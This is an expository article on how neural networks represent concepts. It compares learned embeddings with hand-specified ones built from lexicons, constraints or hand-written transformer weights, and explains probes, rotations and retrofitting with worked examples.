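# Hand-specified and learned structure in neural representations

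## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic, with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. It works only on numbers, so a word or an image must first be converted into a list of numbers. Each layer then turns the list it receives into a new one. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers once decided by hand what each number in such a list should stand for, such as whether something is an animal or whether it is furry. Training now determines this instead, as Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* recounts, and many of the resulting numbers have no meaning that a person could name. How far hand-specified representations could replace learned ones depends partly on what it takes for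 a list of numbers to represent a concept, meaning a property people can name, such as "is an animal".

### From a word to a vector

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. An embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. A list of d numbers is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space of d dimensions or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

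In the simplest case a layer then computes

h = σ(Wx + b),

where x is the incoming vector, W a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets, and σ a fixed function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of h is one unit, or neuron. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, compares the weights to a dictionary that stays fixed after training and h to the result of looking up one input in it. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. Some layers further on, its representation can differ between a river bank and a savings bank, because the model has by then mixed in information from the neighbouring words.

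One usually compares two vectors a and b by taking their dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, which is large when both have large entries in the same places. The length of a vector, |a|, is the square root of a·a. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In a trained language model, the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair" by these measures, because "dog" and "cat" appear in similar contexts.

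### Local and distributed codes

Here are two ways to write four animals as vectors.

| Animal | One-hot code | Mammal | Large | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whale | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sardine | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The one-hot code gives each animal its own unit. Any two different animals have a cosine similarity of 0, so a horse is no more similar to a whale than to a sardine. If each animal's vector instead consists of its values in the three property columns, the cosine similarity is 0.82 for horse and whale, 0.58 for whale and sardine, and 0 for mouse and sardine.

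*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave this contrast its standard names. A local code uses one unit for each entity. A distributed code represents each entity with a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. The "mammal" unit, for example, helps represent three of the four animals. But whether a code is local or distributed depends on which concepts we consider. If the concepts are the properties rather than the animals, the same three columns are a local code, with one unit for "mammal" and one for "large". Lecture slides from the University of Toronto accordingly define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons.

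Local codes appeal to people who build networks by hand, because the builder knows what each part stands for. Hinton and colleagues thought this advantage was partly illusory. If a network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, a person can specify every connection and still not understand the result.

### Reading a concept with a probe

Even if no single unit represents a concept, a researcher can test whether the representation as a whole encodes it, usually with a linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network, collected its representations at each layer, and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's representations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes w·h, a weighted sum of the units' activations, and classifies the concept as present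 when the sum exceeds a threshold. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The pixels already contained the information about the category, and the layers gradually put it into a form that a weighted sum could extract. In their small network for handwritten digits, however, random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, so low probe error does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

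A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this problem and another, that the probe may memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more flexible ones, which can reach high accuracy by memorising.

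### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer has two units, and someone has assigned "animal" to one and "large" to the other. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves a point (a, l) to ((a − l)/√2, (a + l)/√2).

| Item | Before (animal, large) | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| House | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Pebble | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

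The mouse vector has length 1 before and after the rotation, and the elephant vector has length 1.41. The cosine between mouse and elephant stays at 0.71, and the cosine between mouse and house stays at 0. Any rotation in any number of dimensions preserves lengths, distances and cosines, because they are all computed from dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. A rotation is a matrix R with RᵀR = I, so (Ra)·(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a·b.

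A probe can also still read both concepts perfectly after the rotation. Before the rotation, the weights (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 pick out the animals. Afterwards, the weights (0.71, 0.71) do, giving 1 for mouse and elephant and 0 for house and pebble. For "large", the new weights are (−0.71, 0.71), which give 1 for elephant and house and 0 for mouse and pebble.

A single unit no longer has a meaning on its own. The second unit's value is now 0.71 for both a mouse and a house, and someone who inspected only that unit would conclude that it responds to small animals, buildings and, most strongly, elephants. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features.

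Stretching the original "animal" axis threefold raises the cosine between mouse and elephant from 0.71 to 0.95 and lowers the cosine between house and elephant to 0.32. A probe still works if its weight on "animal" is cut to a third of its old value. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule: if an invertible matrix A transforms the representation, transforming the probe's weights by the inverse transpose of A leaves the reading unchanged. Invertible transformations don't generally preserve lengths or cosines. Rotations and reflections preserve both, while uniform rescaling preserves only cosines. Deleting the "large" axis puts mouse and elephant at the same point, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart.

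Anyone who wants to specify a representation by hand can therefore specify three separate things:

- the list of concepts that it carries, which changed only when the axis disappeared;
- the relations among them, or the geometry, which the stretch altered;
- the coordinates, meaning which unit holds which concept, which is all that the rotation touched.

A resource made by people may specify one aspect of a representation and leave the others open. For example, a thesaurus specifies which words should have similar representations, but not what any individual unit stands for.

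### When coordinates and geometry matter

Whether the choice of coordinates for a representation matters depends on what the network does with it next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that multiplying every word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and building M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, gives a model with identical outputs but quite different axes. So there is no reason to expect an axis of a word embedding to mean more than any other direction.

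ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Applied to the rotated plane, it would move the house from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and the "animal" and "large" probes would then both give exactly 0.5, the threshold. In the original plane, it would leave all four items where they were. When the architecture or the training treats the axes differently from other directions, the axes form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such axes, and hold that it makes sense to ask whether a single unit is interpretable only in a privileged basis. Even there, single units are often not interpretable, because of how training distributes computation across units.

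The cosine between two word vectors, though routinely used, also depends on a choice of geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word y after the text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the vector for the text and γ(y) is the output vector for the word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves every probability unchanged but generally changes the cosines between words. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not single out one geometry.

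Park and colleagues propose choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, lie at right angles. This convention is reasonable, but finding right angles afterwards is weak evidence for it, since even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. Yao and colleagues are more demanding, asking researchers who report a geometry that such a transformation could alter to show that it recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything beyond the one run.

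### Features as directions

In the rotated plane, each concept still has a direction, though not along an axis. Much current research assumes that trained networks also represent features as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Elhage and colleagues write the vector for features with strengths x₁, x₂, … as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of feature 1, and so on. They expect this format because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so the next layer can read a direction with little computation. The formula allows more features than dimensions if the directions may overlap (superposition).

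The early evidence came from analogies between words. In the toy plane, elephant minus mouse and house minus pebble are both (0, 1), and after the rotation both are (−0.71, 0.71). In each case, adding the same vector takes the small thing to the large one. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found similar vector differences in a language model that had not been trained to produce them. King − Man + Woman gave a vector very close to Queen, and the method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical forms. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) then proposed model designs meant to preserve such regularities.

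Word vectors did less well on later tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. Part of the problem is the test itself. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, the arrow from France to London points in much the same direction as the arrow from China to Ottawa, even though both pairs are mismatched. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured this effect separately from the regularity of correctly matched pairs, and concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode real regularities.

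Later evidence from language models goes well beyond word pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to categories with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They estimated vectors in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by people.

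The idea that networks represent features as directions is still a hypothesis, and its strongest form, that all features are directions, seems wrong. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for current types of language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some features are directions, and want every such claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the hypothesis among several that the study of network internals relies on but nobody has yet rigorously proven.

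The idea that networks represent concepts as linear directions has survived at least one serious test. Researchers had trained a language model on the moves of the board game Othello, and linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. More flexible probes could recover the board, which suggested that the model stored it non-linearly. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then tried "my piece" against "the opponent's piece", and linear probes reached 99%. This distinction is more useful for choosing a move because the model plays both colours in turn, but it was not among the concepts people had first listed. Nanda also edited the board along the new directions, and the model played moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda called this circumstantial evidence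 that the model uses these directions to choose its moves.

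## Can word embeddings be written by hand?

People have been describing words one at a time for centuries. Thesauruses list synonyms, and WordNet records that a lioness is an animal. A person can write embeddings by hand by turning such descriptions into coordinates, so that every number has a stated meaning. Alternatively, they can specify only how similar the words should be and have a computer find coordinates that fit.

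### Vectors made from dictionaries

In *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and Dyer (2015) used eight lexical resources to build vectors for 119,257 English words. Most word vectors are distributional, meaning that they are computed from the contexts in which words appear in a large body of text, but these vectors use no information about which words occur together. Each coordinate is a property that a word either has (1) or lacks (0). WordNet supplied sets of synonyms and their broader and narrower terms, and FrameNet supplied the kinds of situation that words evoke. Other properties came from Roget's thesaurus, a book of antonyms, and lists of the emotions and colours that people associate with words. For example, "cannibal" has 1s for disgust and fear, and "blood" has a 1 for red. Each vector has 172,418 coordinates, of which only about 34 are 1 for the average word.

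Here are six of the coordinates for four words.

| Word | Positive | Pink | Feeling | Verb | Antonym of "fair" | Positive connotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| beauty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ugly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For vectors of zeros and ones, the cosine is the number of properties two words share divided by the square root of the product of their property counts. On these six coordinates, "love" and "hate" share two properties and have a cosine of 2/√(5 × 2) = 0.63, while "love" and "beauty" have a cosine of 0.77. "Ugly" has a cosine of 0 with both "beauty" and "hate", although only "beauty" is its opposite. The geometry therefore depends on who chooses the concepts and coordinates, and on what the compilers of each resource happened to record.

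Faruqui and Dyer compared these vectors with three sets of distributional vectors. Skip-gram, the best known, learns a word's vector by predicting the words around that word. GloVe and LSA start from counts of how often words occur together. In the results below, "sparse" means the full hand-made vectors.

| Vectors | Coordinates | WS-353 | RG-65 | SimLex | Sentiment | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
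| Skip-gram | 300 | 65.6 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| GloVe | 300 | 60.5 | 76.6 | 36.9 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| LSA | 300 | 67.3 | 77.0 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| Hand-made, sparse | 172,418 | 44.6 | 77.8 | 56.6 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Hand-made, compressed | 300 | 45.4 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Skip-gram and sparse, joined | 172,718 | 67.1 | 80.5 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

The first three scores are correlations (multiplied by 100) between human ratings of word pairs and the pairs' ranking by cosine similarity. The other two are percentages of correct answers from a simple linear classifier. For sentiment, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, using the average of the sentence's word vectors. For bracketing, it decides whether a three-word phrase groups like "local (phone company)" or like "(blood pressure) medicine".

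The hand-made vectors score 13 points higher than skip-gram on SimLex and 21 points lower on WS-353. SimLex gives high ratings only to words with similar meanings, whereas WS-353 also gives them to words that are merely associated, such as "computer" and "keyboard". This pattern is roughly what one would expect, because a thesaurus lists synonyms but not words that are merely associated.

The win on bracketing is harder to interpret because the sparse vectors give the classifier over 500,000 inputs for each phrase, compared with 900 for skip-gram. The phrases also came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences that supplied the vectors' part-of-speech coordinates. Faruqui and Dyer compressed their vectors to 300 coordinates with singular value decomposition, which finds the mixtures of the original properties that best reproduce the whole table. At this length, the hand-made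 vectors beat skip-gram only on SimLex. Compression also removes their main advantage, since each coordinate blends thousands of properties and has no name.

Joining the sparse vectors to skip-gram, by simply writing one after the other, improved on skip-gram in all five tests. The lexicons evidently contain information that skip-gram had not picked up from 300 billion words of text. (Retrofitting, a more careful way to combine the two, adjusts the learned vectors themselves.)

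When these results were published, software usually gave a word the same vector in every sentence. Faruqui and Dyer showed that hand-made vectors were competitive with the learned vectors of that time, which are much easier to match than the representations inside a current language model.

### Specifying only the similarities

The second option is to specify how similar words should be, without naming the coordinates. In the online post *Design-First Embedding Construction*, Amano placed 205 Japanese words in a 256-dimensional space by writing 35 constraints on their cosines. For example, "give" and "teach" had to have a cosine of 0.95, "sad" and "painful" 0.85, and "happy" and "sad" −0.15. A standard optimisation routine took 0.2 seconds to find vectors that met every constraint exactly. Amano describes this as construction without training. The routine does adjust numbers to reduce an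 error, much as training does, but a person wrote the targets.

Zero error is less impressive than it sounds, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Write the desired cosines for n words as a table C, with ones on the diagonal. If vectors x₁, …, xₙ of length 1 have these cosines, then for any weights w₁, …, wₙ,

|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|² = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ.

The left side is a squared length, so the right side can never be negative. A table that passes this test for every choice of weights is called positive semidefinite. Passing also guarantees that vectors with those cosines exist. Any such table can be factored as C = QΛQᵀ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, and the rows of QΛ^½ are then n vectors in n dimensions with exactly the cosines in C. So 205 dimensions are enough for any consistent table of 205 words, and Amano had 51 more than that.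 Zero error shows that the 35 constraints were compatible, but not that they describe the words well, since compatible constraints on nonsense words could be met just as exactly.

The constraints also leave almost everything open. There are 205 × 204 / 2 = 20,910 pairs of words, and 35 constraints cover 0.17% of them if each concerns one pair. They can then mention at most 70 words, so at least 135 words have no specified relation to any other. Even the words they do mention remain loosely placed. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, by Schubert (2021), gives the exact range for a third cosine when two are known:

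cos(a, b)·cos(b, c) ± √((1 − cos²(a, b))(1 − cos²(b, c))).

Given Amano's values for the pairs "happy"/"sad" and "sad"/"painful", the cosine between "happy" and "painful" can be anything from −0.65 to 0.39. A designer who cares about that pair has to add another constraint.

When similarities are high, the range is narrow and constraints start to conflict. If a and b have a cosine of 0.95, and so do b and c, the formula gives a minimum of 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805 for a and c. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so a and c can be at most about 36 degrees apart. Adding dimensions does not change this limit. If a designer gives "bank" a cosine of 0.95 with both "shore" and "lender", then "shore" and "lender" must have a cosine of at least 0.805, which is too high for words with such different meanings. To keep those two at right angles, the designer can give "bank" a cosine of at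 most about 0.71 with both.

Vectors with fewer dimensions than there are words may be unable to reproduce even a consistent table of scores exactly. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) points out that the smallest number of dimensions that can do so is the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. A table in which all 119,257 of Faruqui and Dyer's words are unrelated has rank 119,257, so 300-dimensional vectors could only approximate it.

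Amano does not claim that such spaces could replace general-purpose embeddings, and says the method is untested with larger numbers of constraints. Amano instead proposes using them as test objects for interpretability research, since their geometry is known in advance. That seems reasonable for the specified pairs. But rotating the whole space would satisfy the same constraints, so a researcher could not use the space to test whether a method finds the right axes.

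### Writing the weights as well

Embeddings affect a network's output only through its later layers. In *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a LessWrong user called MadHatter set out to write those layers by hand too, for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. MadHatter names each axis of the embedding space, calls these named axes semes, and writes each word's embedding as a sum of them. "Cat" is cat + singular + noun. "Sat" is sit + verb + past tense, plus a seme marking that the verb needs a subject. A weight matrix is written as a list of connections from one seme to another, each with a numerical weight.

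The post's main example is a rule that an adjective should modify something, so "She saw a red apple" passes and "She saw a red" does not. The rule is implemented with attention, the operation that moves information between words in a transformer. Each word has a query and a key, and the dot product of one word's query with another's key determines how much information the first word receives from the second. MadHatter wrote the matrices so that an adjective's query matches a noun's key. "Red" therefore receives the mark "licensed" from "apple", and a later layer can reject any sentence with an unlicensed adjective.

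The details are easy to get wrong. MadHatter leaves word order out of the worked example as unnecessary, but without it the query for "red" in "She saw a red" matches nothing. Attention always totals 1, so "red" would draw equally on all six tokens, including the start and end markers. Two of the six carry the mark, so "red" would end up one-third licensed. The full rule avoids this by also directing each word towards the next one, which here is the harmless end marker.

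Using this method, MadHatter built an English-to-French translator for about 150 sentences, a grammar checker for a couple of hundred, and a small sentiment scorer. MadHatter revised the rules after seeing where they failed on the same sentences, so the networks' success on those sentences is weak evidence that they would work on new ones. MadHatter calls the results crude and estimates that matching a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years.

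The difficulty with these embeddings is representing meaning. Their grammatical part is a feature code, in which "cat" and "mat" share "singular" and "noun". But their meanings are one-hot, because the only other seme in "cat" is "cat" itself. Any two singular nouns written this way therefore have a cosine of 2/3, whether they are "cat" and "dog" or "cat" and "mat". MadHatter thinks that semes for meaning should overlap in a smaller space, but treated them as separate axes for the time being. One reader objected that people had spent decades writing rules for language by hand, and that the consensus was that some learning from data is necessary.

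Language models have since taken over much of this work. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, without training them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout. In one such network, only 815 of 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two language models translated a written network back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. Some of the network's units tracked the ball's direction and others predicted where it would land, so the network was in effect a compiled program.

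Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. It wrote detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy over three attempts. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same architecture gives 97%. Breakout can be played with a short rule, moving the paddle to where the ball will land, but no comparable rule identifies a handwritten 9, and Astra's networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

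Hand-specified models can do some language tasks but not others. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers and revise them after seeing their scores. The models were perfect on 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting. To classify questions into six types, Claude wrote about 400 keyword patterns, which scored 87.3%. The models did worse at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

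### Coverage, context and upkeep

Like a keyword list, an embedding made from a lexicon fails on words the lexicon leaves out. Most of the 119,257 words in Faruqui and Dyer's vocabulary have thin descriptions. Their WordNet features cover 10,794 words, their thesaurus and antonym features 35,693, and their FrameNet features 9,462. Even if these lists did not overlap, more than 63,000 words would appear in none of them. Those words are described only by 108 broad properties, such as part of speech, general category and emotional tone, so any two with the same few properties get identical vectors.

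A word that is in no lexicon gets no vector, whereas a distributional method needs only some examples of its use. Current language models make this problem worse because many of their tokens are fragments of words, and it is hard to say what properties a fragment should have. MadHatter, who used whole words to save labour, gives "particul" as an example of a token from trained transformers.

*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim) shows one way to get coverage without writing every entry by hand. A language model wrote a program that filled over 97% of another model's stored weights, and training determined the rest. The program computed those weights from statistics of 31.8 billion tokens of text, so the content still comes from a corpus even when a person or a language model writes the procedure.

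Words with several meanings also make this difficult. WordNet lists 11 noun senses of "book", and *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020), which built vectors for senses, had to choose the right sense for each word before comparing two words. Faruqui and Dyer instead gave "film" the properties of both the noun and the verb. Ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to replace the embedding table, because trained models also separate the senses of "bank" only in later layers. Some networks even learn to use token embeddings that stay frozen throughout training. Ambiguity is a much bigger problem for writing the later layers by hand, because they have to handle every combination of words.

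Human judgements of similarity also come in degrees. On SimLex's scale from 0 to 10, "listen" and "hear" score 8.17, and "book" and "text" score 6.35, but a lexicon usually records only whether a relation holds. Counting the properties two words share gives a rough scale. Another approach is to count the steps between words in WordNet and fit vectors to these distances. In *Making Fast Graph-based Algorithms with Graph Metric Embeddings* (2019), vectors fitted this way agreed better with human ratings of nouns than WordNet's own distances did. People still specify the relations, but the fitted coordinates no longer correspond to named properties.

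Someone also has to keep hand-written embeddings up to date. Faruqui and Dyer took their antonyms from a book published in 1913. Adding a word to their table takes a few dozen entries, which is manageable, but specifying similarities pair by pair is not, because a vocabulary of their size has about 7.1 billion pairs.

The best case for hand-made vectors is that they are readable, take little computation to build and need no corpus. The last two advantages are limited because the vectors depend on lexical resources. Faruqui and Dyer had no parameters to fit, but they acknowledge that these resources are expensive to construct and that good vectors may be possible only for languages that have them. Plain text is available for many languages and subjects that no lexicon covers.

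Readability is the stronger argument, and Mehta and colleagues give an example. They had Claude write features of words to predict brain scans of a person listening to stories. Claude's best model for one version of the data was a lexicon that sorts words into 43 categories, such as animals and perception, and pools them over the last ten words. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.085 with the scans, compared with 0.083 for features from GPT-2 XL, a trained language model from 2019. The comparison gives the lexicon an unfair advantage, because Claude had revised it over thousands of rounds using scores from the same stories.

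In an earlier search, the score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in a single step. Mehta and colleagues read the new features and found that they encoded only a word's position in the story. The recordings started high and ended low in every scan, regardless of the story, and the features captured this decline. The researchers could then cut the affected stretches from the data. The problem would have been harder to find in unnamed coordinates.

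## What does correcting learned vectors with a lexicon achieve?

Joining a word's hand-made vector to its skip-gram vector helped in every test that Faruqui and Dyer ran, but it left each word with 172,718 coordinates. Retrofitting combines hand-made and learned information without lengthening the learned vectors. It moves them so that words people have linked in a lexicon end up closer together, and the other relations between words still come from training.

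### Averaging a word with its neighbours

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, treat a lexicon as a graph, with an edge between any two words that it relates. Each word i has a learned vector q̂ᵢ, and the method looks for new vectors qᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ|qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ βᵢⱼ|qᵢ − qⱼ|².

The first sum runs over the words and penalises moving a word away from its learned vector. The second runs over the edges and penalises any distance between linked words. Setting the derivative for one word to zero gives an update rule,

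qᵢ = (αᵢq̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼqⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the neighbours of i. Faruqui and colleagues set every α to 1 and every β to 1 divided by the number of neighbours that word i has. The βs then add up to 1, so each step moves a word to the midpoint between its original vector and the current mean of its neighbours. A word with fifty synonyms therefore feels no stronger a pull than a word with one, and a word with none stays where it was.

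Suppose two words start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and share an edge. The first update moves the first word to (0.5, 0.5). The second word then moves to the midpoint between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which is (0.25, 0.75), and the first word moves back to (0.625, 0.375). They settle at (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8, but they remain apart because each is still pulled toward its original position. About ten rounds are enough in practice, and correcting 100,000 words with 300 coordinates each takes about five seconds.

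### Better synonyms, worse analogies

Faruqui and colleagues corrected several sets of vectors with four graphs. For skip-gram, the scores changed as follows.

| Vectors | TOEFL synonyms | MEN similarity | WS-353 similarity | Syntactic analogies | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram alone | 85.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| + PPDB | +10.7 | +5.4 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| + WordNet synonyms | +9.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −13.6 | +0.7 |
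| + WordNet synonyms, broader and narrower terms | +9.3 | +2.5 | +1.9 | −10.7 | −0.3 |
| + FrameNet | +1.3 | −3.2 | −4.9 | −7.3 | +0.5 |

A TOEFL question asks which of four words is closest in meaning to a fifth, for example whether "rug" is closest to "sofa", "ottoman", "carpet" or "hallway". A list of synonyms helps with this, as expected, but the test has only 80 questions, so a gain of 10.7 points is eight or nine more correct answers. The analogy test, with questions such as "walking is to walked as swimming is to what?", has 10,675 questions, so a loss of 13.6 points is about 1,450 more wrong answers.

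The lexicon that helped most often, PPDB (the Paraphrase Database), is the least hand-made of the four. A program built it from human-translated texts by linking English words that correspond to the same foreign word. FrameNet, which linguists wrote, made the similarity scores worse in two of the three tests. It groups words by the kind of situation they evoke, so "push" and "growth" share a group and retrofitting treats them as near-synonyms.

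Faruqui and colleagues attribute the losses on analogies to the test being about grammar, while the lexicons add information about meaning. A small example shows how adding information about meaning can damage information about grammar. The first coordinate stands for meaning and the second for past tense, with "walk" at (1, 0), "walked" at (1, 1), "stroll" at (3, 0) and "strolled" at (3, 1). The analogy works because the arrow from present to past is (0, 1) for both verbs. WordNet lists words in their base form, so it links "walk" with "stroll" but not "walked" with "strolled". Retrofitting moves "walk" to (1.67, 0) and "stroll" to (2.33, 0) and leaves the past tenses where they were. The arrows are now (−0.67, 1) and (0.67, 1), and their cosine has dropped from 1 to 0.38.

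If the lexicon also linked "walked" with "strolled", those two would move by the same amounts and both arrows would still be (0, 1). This may be why PPDB lowers skip-gram's analogy score by only 2.3 points, since a database built from running text contains inflected forms. Vectors that are already bad at analogies have less accuracy to lose, and one set that started at 10.9% gained 5.3 points from PPDB.

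### Opposites and other relations

Retrofitting can pull words together but cannot push them apart. This is a serious limitation because opposites appear in nearly the same contexts. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and "expensive" is close to "inexpensive". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) added a penalty for antonyms with similar vectors. With the paper's settings, the penalty for a pair of antonyms is max(0, cos), which reaches zero once their vectors are at right angles, and the penalty for a pair of synonyms is 1 − cos. A third term helps preserve what the vectors had learned from text by penalising any fall in cosine between words that were close neighbours at the start. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

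On SimLex, which measures only similarity of meaning, antonyms helped more than synonyms. GloVe's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.46 with PPDB synonyms alone, to 0.52 with WordNet antonyms alone, and to 0.58 with both. Retrofitting reached 0.53. But Faruqui and Dyer's hand-made vectors also score 0.58 without using any text, so the corrected GloVe vectors only match the lexicons on this test. Starting from better vectors gives a higher score, and those already trained on PPDB rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

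The practical gains were smaller. Mrkšić and colleagues used the vectors in a dialogue system that has to distinguish requests for cheap restaurants from requests for expensive ones. Counter-fitting GloVe raised the system's accuracy from 72.5% to 73.4% for restaurants and from 60.9% to 62.8% for tourist information. They do not expect the same vectors to be better for measuring whether words are related, which makes sense because once two opposites are at right angles, their cosine is the same as that of two unrelated words.

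Retrofitting treats any two linked items as similar, and antonymy is only one of the relations for which this is wrong. *Retrofitting Distributional Embeddings to Knowledge Graphs with Functional Relations* (Lengerich, Maas and Potts, 2017) illustrates the problem with *The Lord of the Rings*. A graph links Aragorn to the healing herb athelas, the herb to an illness called the Black Breath, and the illness to the Nazgûl. Retrofitting along these edges would move Aragorn's vector closer to those of his enemies, the Nazgûl.

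Their method gives each type of relation r its own matrix Aᵣ and offset bᵣ, and replaces the edge penalty |qᵢ − qⱼ|² with |Aᵣqⱼ + bᵣ − qᵢ|². Ordinary retrofitting is the case where Aᵣ is the identity and bᵣ is zero, while Aᵣ = −I would put antonyms in opposite directions. They tested the method by hiding one type of FrameNet relation at a time, correcting the vectors with the rest, and training a classifier to predict the hidden links. Ordinary retrofitting slightly lowered accuracy for five of the nine types. For "See Also" links, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.8% with ordinary retrofitting but rose to 91.9% with the new method. A person still specifies which relations hold, but training has to find the matrices that determine how those relations are represented in the vector space.

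### Words the lexicon leaves out

All of these methods leave most of the vocabulary untouched. In *Post-Specialisation* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2018), about 640,000 pairs of synonyms and 12,000 pairs of antonyms covered only 16.6% of the words in one set of vectors. To reach the rest, Vulić and colleagues first corrected the covered words with Attract-Repel, a relative of counter-fitting introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017). Attract-Repel moves two synonyms closer together only if some other word is too close to one of them by comparison. Vulić and colleagues then trained a network with five hidden layers to predict each covered word's corrected vector from its original one, and applied the network to all the words that the lexicon lacks.

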